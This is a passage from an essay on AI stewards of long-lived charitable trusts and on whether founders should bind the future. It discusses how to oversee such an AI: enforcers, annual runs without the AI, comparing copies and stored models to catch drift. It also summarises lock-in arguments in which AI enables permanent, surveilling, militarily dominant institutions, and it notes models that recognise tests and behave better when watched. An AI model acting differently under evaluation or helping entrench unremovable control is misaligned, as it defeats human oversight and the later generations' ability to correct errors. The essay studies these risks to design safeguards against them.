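NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. Even with full access, an inspector visiting for six weeks or four months could catch a model that was already misbehaving but could hardly detect a change that took ten years. The coastal fund's enforcer would serve for seven years, long enough to compare three or four models, and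 should run the same set of cases on each. Recent models sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during an inspection is weaker evidence of how they behave at other times. The enforcer should compare the test results with the AI's real grants.

An evaluator who finds a problem also needs some way to stop it. Before the October access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small, was too close socially to the company's staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed social ties between its staff and those of AI companies. It was willing to criticise Anthropic's evidence in May, which partly answers Gyges, but it still has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A Jersey enforcer is in a stronger position, because her right to go to court comes from statute and the trustee cannot cancel it.

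That right would be worth little if the fund could not function without the AI. A judge might hesitate to suspend a failing steward during storm season if nobody else knew how to pay the pumping station's operators. The deed should therefore require the trust company to run the fund without the AI for two weeks every year, with its own staff making the payments and approving repairs. The developer's contract should also require it to hand over the records in a form that a competitor's model can read, so that a replacement can come from a different company.

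### Why an AI might still do better

The trustee in *Keech v Sandford* took a beneficiary's lease for himself. An AI has no use for a lease, so it would not face that temptation. The companies that sell and maintain the AI could still act out of greed, but a court can fine them and the enforcer can read their contracts.

An AI can also keep much fuller records. A trustee's minutes usually record the board's decision but little of the argument. An AI system could store every document it consulted, every option it rejected and every forecast it used, so an engineer in 2101 could check why it refused a sea wall in 2045. To search so much material, the enforcer would need her own AI tools, preferably from another developer.

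An AI steward's greatest advantage may be that people can copy it. Before a large grant, the trust company could give ten copies the same files, in a different order for each copy, and see whether they agree. Menon and colleagues found that small changes in context could alter how well a model resisted inherited drift, and this test would expose that kind of instability. If four copies refused a grant that six approved, the protector would know that the case was close. Agreement among all ten would be weaker evidence because they share the same training, so the trust company should also ask models from other developers.

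The founder's held-back answers, which could test a settlor-trained AI during his lifetime, could also test each candidate model before it took over, provided they never entered its training data. The trust company could then store a copy of the 2026 model and put the same new cases to it and to the model in charge in 2060. The old model's answers should carry no authority, because it would know nothing of later engineering or of how the city had changed. But if the two models' answers differed widely, the enforcer would have a reason to ask what had changed. A family trust cannot make this comparison, because it cannot consult its first trustee as he was 34 years earlier.

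## Whether founders should be able to bind the future

A stored copy of the 2026 model would help an enforcer notice when the coastal fund's AI had drifted, but it could also hold a fund to its founder's wishes long after people had good reason to abandon them. Human trustees have rarely been that faithful, because they die and their successors read the deed differently. If an AI steward could keep to a purpose for centuries, it would matter much more whether founders should be able to bind a fund to one for that long.

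### The case for binding

The argument for letting founders do so has three premises:

1. People may decide what happens to property they own, including after they die.
2. Living people are tempted to spend what later generations will need.
3. People not yet born cannot defend their share, so it is safe only if the living cannot undo the founder's commitment.

The second premise is the easiest to defend. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that markets and democracy should govern even the far future, but accept that prices reflect the preferences of people trading now, who usually care little about the distant future. They hope longer lives will help, since someone who expects to live a thousand years has selfish reasons to plan ahead. But they admit such a person might invest mainly for private benefit, which would do nothing for the unborn.

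### Jefferson and the rights of the dead

The first premise is more doubtful. In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson called it self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take its income without using it up. Jefferson held that the dead have no rights over property, and that heirs inherit only because their society's rules let them. On this view, a founder's instructions have only the force that living people choose to give them. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that much of this was commonplace at the time.

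Jefferson then worked out how long one generation could bind the next. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive on any day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, most of the people who had agreed to a law would be dead, so he thought the law should expire. He applied this rule to debts, constitutions, and land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. Under his rule, the coastal fund would end in 2045, 56 years before its first beneficiary is born. Adults live longer now, which would lengthen the term, but not to the 75 years needed to reach that birth.

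Jefferson thought that being able to repeal a law was no substitute for having it expire, because factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and a majority often cannot get its way. This is a possible reply to defenders of long trusts who argue that the living can always repeal a law they dislike.

Yet Jefferson's letter also describes living people robbing later ones. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa on terms that required no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝ per cent a year for ever (equivalent to a 5 per cent loan with 19 years of unpaid interest added to the debt). The borrowers would spend the money on food and drink, and their successors would have to pay the interest. To prevent this, Jefferson wanted France's new constitution to forbid any debt the nation could not repay within 19 years. That clause would bind later legislatures for the sake of people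 not yet born, though on his theory it would itself lapse after 19 years. His principle gives the residents of 2045 no right to use up what later people need, but it doesn't provide anyone to stop them.

*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's reply that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. He argued that improvements made by earlier generations create a debt for anyone who benefits from them, which the living settle by carrying out the wishes of the dead. A founder's $100 million is more like an improvement than like the earth. But Madison's argument gives a founder no claim over people who get nothing from the gift, and it does not show that the debt lasts forever.

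A better, practical defence of the first premise is that people will give less to distant causes if they expect their successors to ignore the terms. This is a good reason for the living to respect founders' wishes, but it is compatible with limits on those wishes.

### How far a founder can see

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill based property on people's right to what they have produced or received by gift or fair agreement. But he thought an owner who fixed the heirs for every later generation was using the power of bequest against humanity's permanent interests. In an 1833 essay on church and corporation property, he proposed that a founder's directions bind for the founder's lifetime and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could foresee.

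Mill's test suits the coastal fund fairly well. A founder in 2026 can foresee that the sea will still threaten low-lying cities in 2101, but not which defences will work best then or whether people will still want to live there. The test therefore supports a firm aim with flexible methods for about a century, and gives weaker support after that.

Modern critics of perpetual charitable foundations, such as the political theorist Rob Reich, have taken up Mill's 1833 essay. The blog post *Perpetual Foundations* (2020) objects that Reich glosses over parts of Mill's argument. It also notes that attacks on perpetual endowments were already a long-standing anti-Catholic theme in Mill's day, so some critics objected more to Catholic endowments than to control by the dead. When Mill returned to the subject in 1869, The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* remarked that he was cautious compared with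 more drastic reformers.

Higgins, in *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, makes the case for limiting foundations' lives, citing two older critics. The English judge Arthur Hobhouse argued in 1880 that if even the noblest founders' plans become unsuitable, society should expect worse from those of ordinary founders. Julius Rosenwald, an American philanthropist, wrote in 1930 that perpetual trusts were wasteful and often harmful. A limited life makes sense for a fund fighting a disease that money could cure now, but it is less useful against a danger that will be worst after 2100, because a fund that had to spend everything within a generation might have to build defences decades too early.

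The third premise, that only an irreversible commitment is enough, goes too far. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it corrects errors. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, as long as they can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. The ability to correct errors matters more as the future becomes harder to predict, and an irreversible trust gives it up.

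Error correction works poorly, however, when the people harmed by a mistake have no vote. If the coastal fund spent too much in 2045, the harm might not appear until 2110. The unborn therefore need a commitment that living residents cannot undo for their own benefit, but it need not be irrevocable. A court that hears from an independent advocate can correct a founder's mistake without giving the residents the money.

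### Why no trust has stayed the same for ever

According to Catholic Answers, medieval lawyers regarded a property-owning religious community as an everlasting body, "as if in it no one may ever die". Its members were called "gens de main morte", or people of the dead hand. But individual monks died, so each generation had to learn the founder's wishes again.

New people also bring new beliefs. In Huntingdonshire, an endowment for an annual lecture against witchcraft outlasted the belief in witches. An AI that followed the founder's instructions exactly would have continued to denounce witches, but one nineteenth-century writer suggested that a preacher could honourably take the fee for a sermon explaining that the founder had been deluded.

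Forgetting has a similar effect, because a deed records very little of what its author thought. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) notes, for example, that nobody can now ask the Bible's authors about technologies they never imagined. Trustees fill such gaps with their own opinions, which usually reflect their own time.

The evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter to political change is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A long life alone would therefore not make an AI steward permanent, because rivals and rebellions would still threaten it.

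### How advanced AI could make a purpose last

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove these limits as well. They discuss lock-in, a state in which particular goals or institutions persist for a very long time and can hardly be changed. They claim that lock-in would be feasible, though not necessarily likely, if AI could do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument has three steps.

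The institution first has to store its goal without errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a given period. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 3,400, and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. If a computer repairs the faulty copies after each period, the errors do not build up. Keeping copies in different places protects against a fire or flood destroying them all. The institution could also store an AI that had discussed hundreds of hard cases with the founders and could judge new ones, and a settlor-trained AI would be an early version of this.

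The institution then has to keep acting on the goal, even though an AI may change as it learns about the world. For important decisions, it would restart the original AI judges, which would have had no chance to drift. Several copies would hear the evidence in different orders. The institution would also reset its working systems often, have less exposed copies supervise them, and test each successor in simulated crises. If some argument kept changing the judges' minds, a cautious institution could stop them from hearing it. It could even halt philosophy and technology. Such limits would guard against drift, but they would also prevent the institution from learning that its founders were wrong.

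Finally, the institution has to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one with uncontested military and economic power. AI systems would do the work of its soldiers, officials and engineers, so no strike or mutiny could stop it. It could assign an AI to watch every person if necessary. They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

They consider the second step the least certain because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. In the handover tests of 2026, several models continued a predecessor's drift even though they had the original instruction. Those models fell well short of the AI that the argument assumes, so the tests show that the step is hard now, but not that it will stay hard.

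Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, builds on this work. MacAskill compares restarting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He calls death a "natural brake" on values, which people might also remove by living indefinitely or by designing their successors to share their views. A regime that designed its citizens this way would not need to suppress dissent, because they would sincerely support it.

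MacAskill also argues that rulers would not need all this technology at the start. A government that could secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that the variance in how valuable the future will be, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, though this is a personal judgement and not derived from data.

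MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy the words unchanged. They say advanced AI might do something new by making the commitments themselves binding, whether or not later readers agree with them.

### Competition, error and shocks

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) replies that long life does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software decays too. Immortal stewards could also compete with one another. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition has caused some of history's largest changes, such as the rise of agriculture, without anyone choosing them. He thinks only a world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong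 advantage for defenders could prevent more such changes.

If they are right, a creed is less likely to be locked in, but the coastal fund is in more danger. A steward that reinvested everything would outgrow one that spent money on sea walls, and might eventually have more influence over the city.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a related objection, that a single fixed goal would be a handicap because an intelligent agent needs many values to cope with an unpredictable world. This applies well to a steward with rivals, but a dominant institution could survive being inefficient. A steward can also keep its aim fixed while changing its methods, as the coastal fund's AI should.

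The argument then depends on whether a dominant institution could arise. Goldstein and Salib observe that none has ever existed in the sense the argument requires. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why many rival groups would agree to give up these protections. MacAskill, however, expects rapid progress in AI to turn one country's small lead into a decisive one. Finnveden and colleagues add that a world government has not been technically possible for long, so its absence proves little. We cannot settle this disagreement from history, because AI has never been able to do all the work that rulers need from other people.

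Finnveden and colleagues are less worried about outside shocks. They cite an estimate that the chance of a natural disaster destroying civilisation this century is about 1 in 10,000, and AI systems could survive many disasters that people could not. An ordinary trust is much more fragile. Henry VIII's Parliament dissolved England's monasteries in a few years, and a modern legislature could dissolve the coastal fund just as quickly. A single AI-run trust is therefore no threat to the next million years. The nearer risk is that the law protects thousands of these trusts, each keeping some wealth or political influence committed to its founder's views.

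Preventing lock-in has its own danger. MacAskill accepts a "lock-in paradox", in which society must fix some institutions in place to stop worse ones from becoming permanent. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to do that could itself cause lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. But founders could want to protect their institutions from change for very different purposes.

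### Two faithful stewards

Suppose two founders each set aside $100 million in 2026. They use the same AI model, trust company and deed, except for the clause that states the purpose. One AI must keep a city habitable, and the other must keep its founder's creed in power in that city by paying for schools that teach it, newspapers that praise it and candidates who will govern by it. Assume that the law allows both funds and that both AIs are perfectly faithful.

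Most people who do not share the creed would want only the first fund to succeed. The simplest way to arrange this would be a rule about form, which a court could apply without asking what each fund is for.

A time limit does not work. A 50-year term would end both funds in 2076, 25 years before the city fund's first beneficiary is born. By then the creed fund would have had 50 years to educate the voters, and a friendly council could continue its work with public money. A longer term would help the city fund but also the creed fund.

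A cap on size has a similar fault. With a cap of $200 million, each fund would have at most about $6 million a year to spend at a 3 per cent return. The city fund would need almost seven years' income to pay for a $40 million sea wall, but $6 million a year could transform the city's elections. The caps that Crawford proposes for purpose trusts would limit how much wealth founders tie up, but a capped fund could still buy considerable influence.

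Review by the living might be the worst of the three. If residents voted every 25 years on renewing each fund, they might end the city fund to get its money. Many of those voting on the creed fund would have attended its schools, so the better its AI had done its job, the more easily the fund would be renewed. Jefferson's warning about captured assemblies applies here. A court would be a safer reviewer only while the creed's politicians did not choose the judges.

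A fourth rule, which works better, would forbid a steward from spending money to influence anyone who can review, amend or end its trust. The city's AI could still build walls under this rule, but the creed's AI could not carry out its purpose, which is to win those people over.

The rule looks like one about form because it applies to every fund and doesn't depend on whether a creed is true. But a judge would have to decide what counts as influence, since a popular sea wall might also win votes. The rule would stop the city fund from campaigning for stricter building laws. It would also have stopped a fund from campaigning to abolish slavery or give women the vote, and a judge who made an exception for those causes would be judging their content.

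Judges have reason to be wary of ranking creeds by merit. English courts refuse charitable status to political purposes partly because they cannot tell whether a change in the law would benefit the public. A judge who ranked creeds in 2026 would, like a founder, be binding the future to the opinions of the time.

Some judgement of a purpose's content seems unavoidable, but it can be narrow. A court could ask whether later people would still be able to reject the purpose if the steward fully achieved it. People in 2130 could decide that the sea wall was a mistake and move away, but they would find it much harder to reject a creed that their schools, newspapers and government had all served for a century. The court would need to consider how each purpose would affect people, but not whether the creed is true.

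This test would allow some bad purposes, such as paying landlords to exclude a religious minority, so ordinary law would still have to forbid those. It would also rightly allow a creed fund that only maintained places of worship and fed the poor, because people could accept the food without following the creed.

The coastal fund passes the test as long as its AI stays out of politics. The deed should therefore forbid the AI from funding election campaigns, news coverage or the selection of judges and enforcers, even if a friendlier council would build the sea wall sooner.
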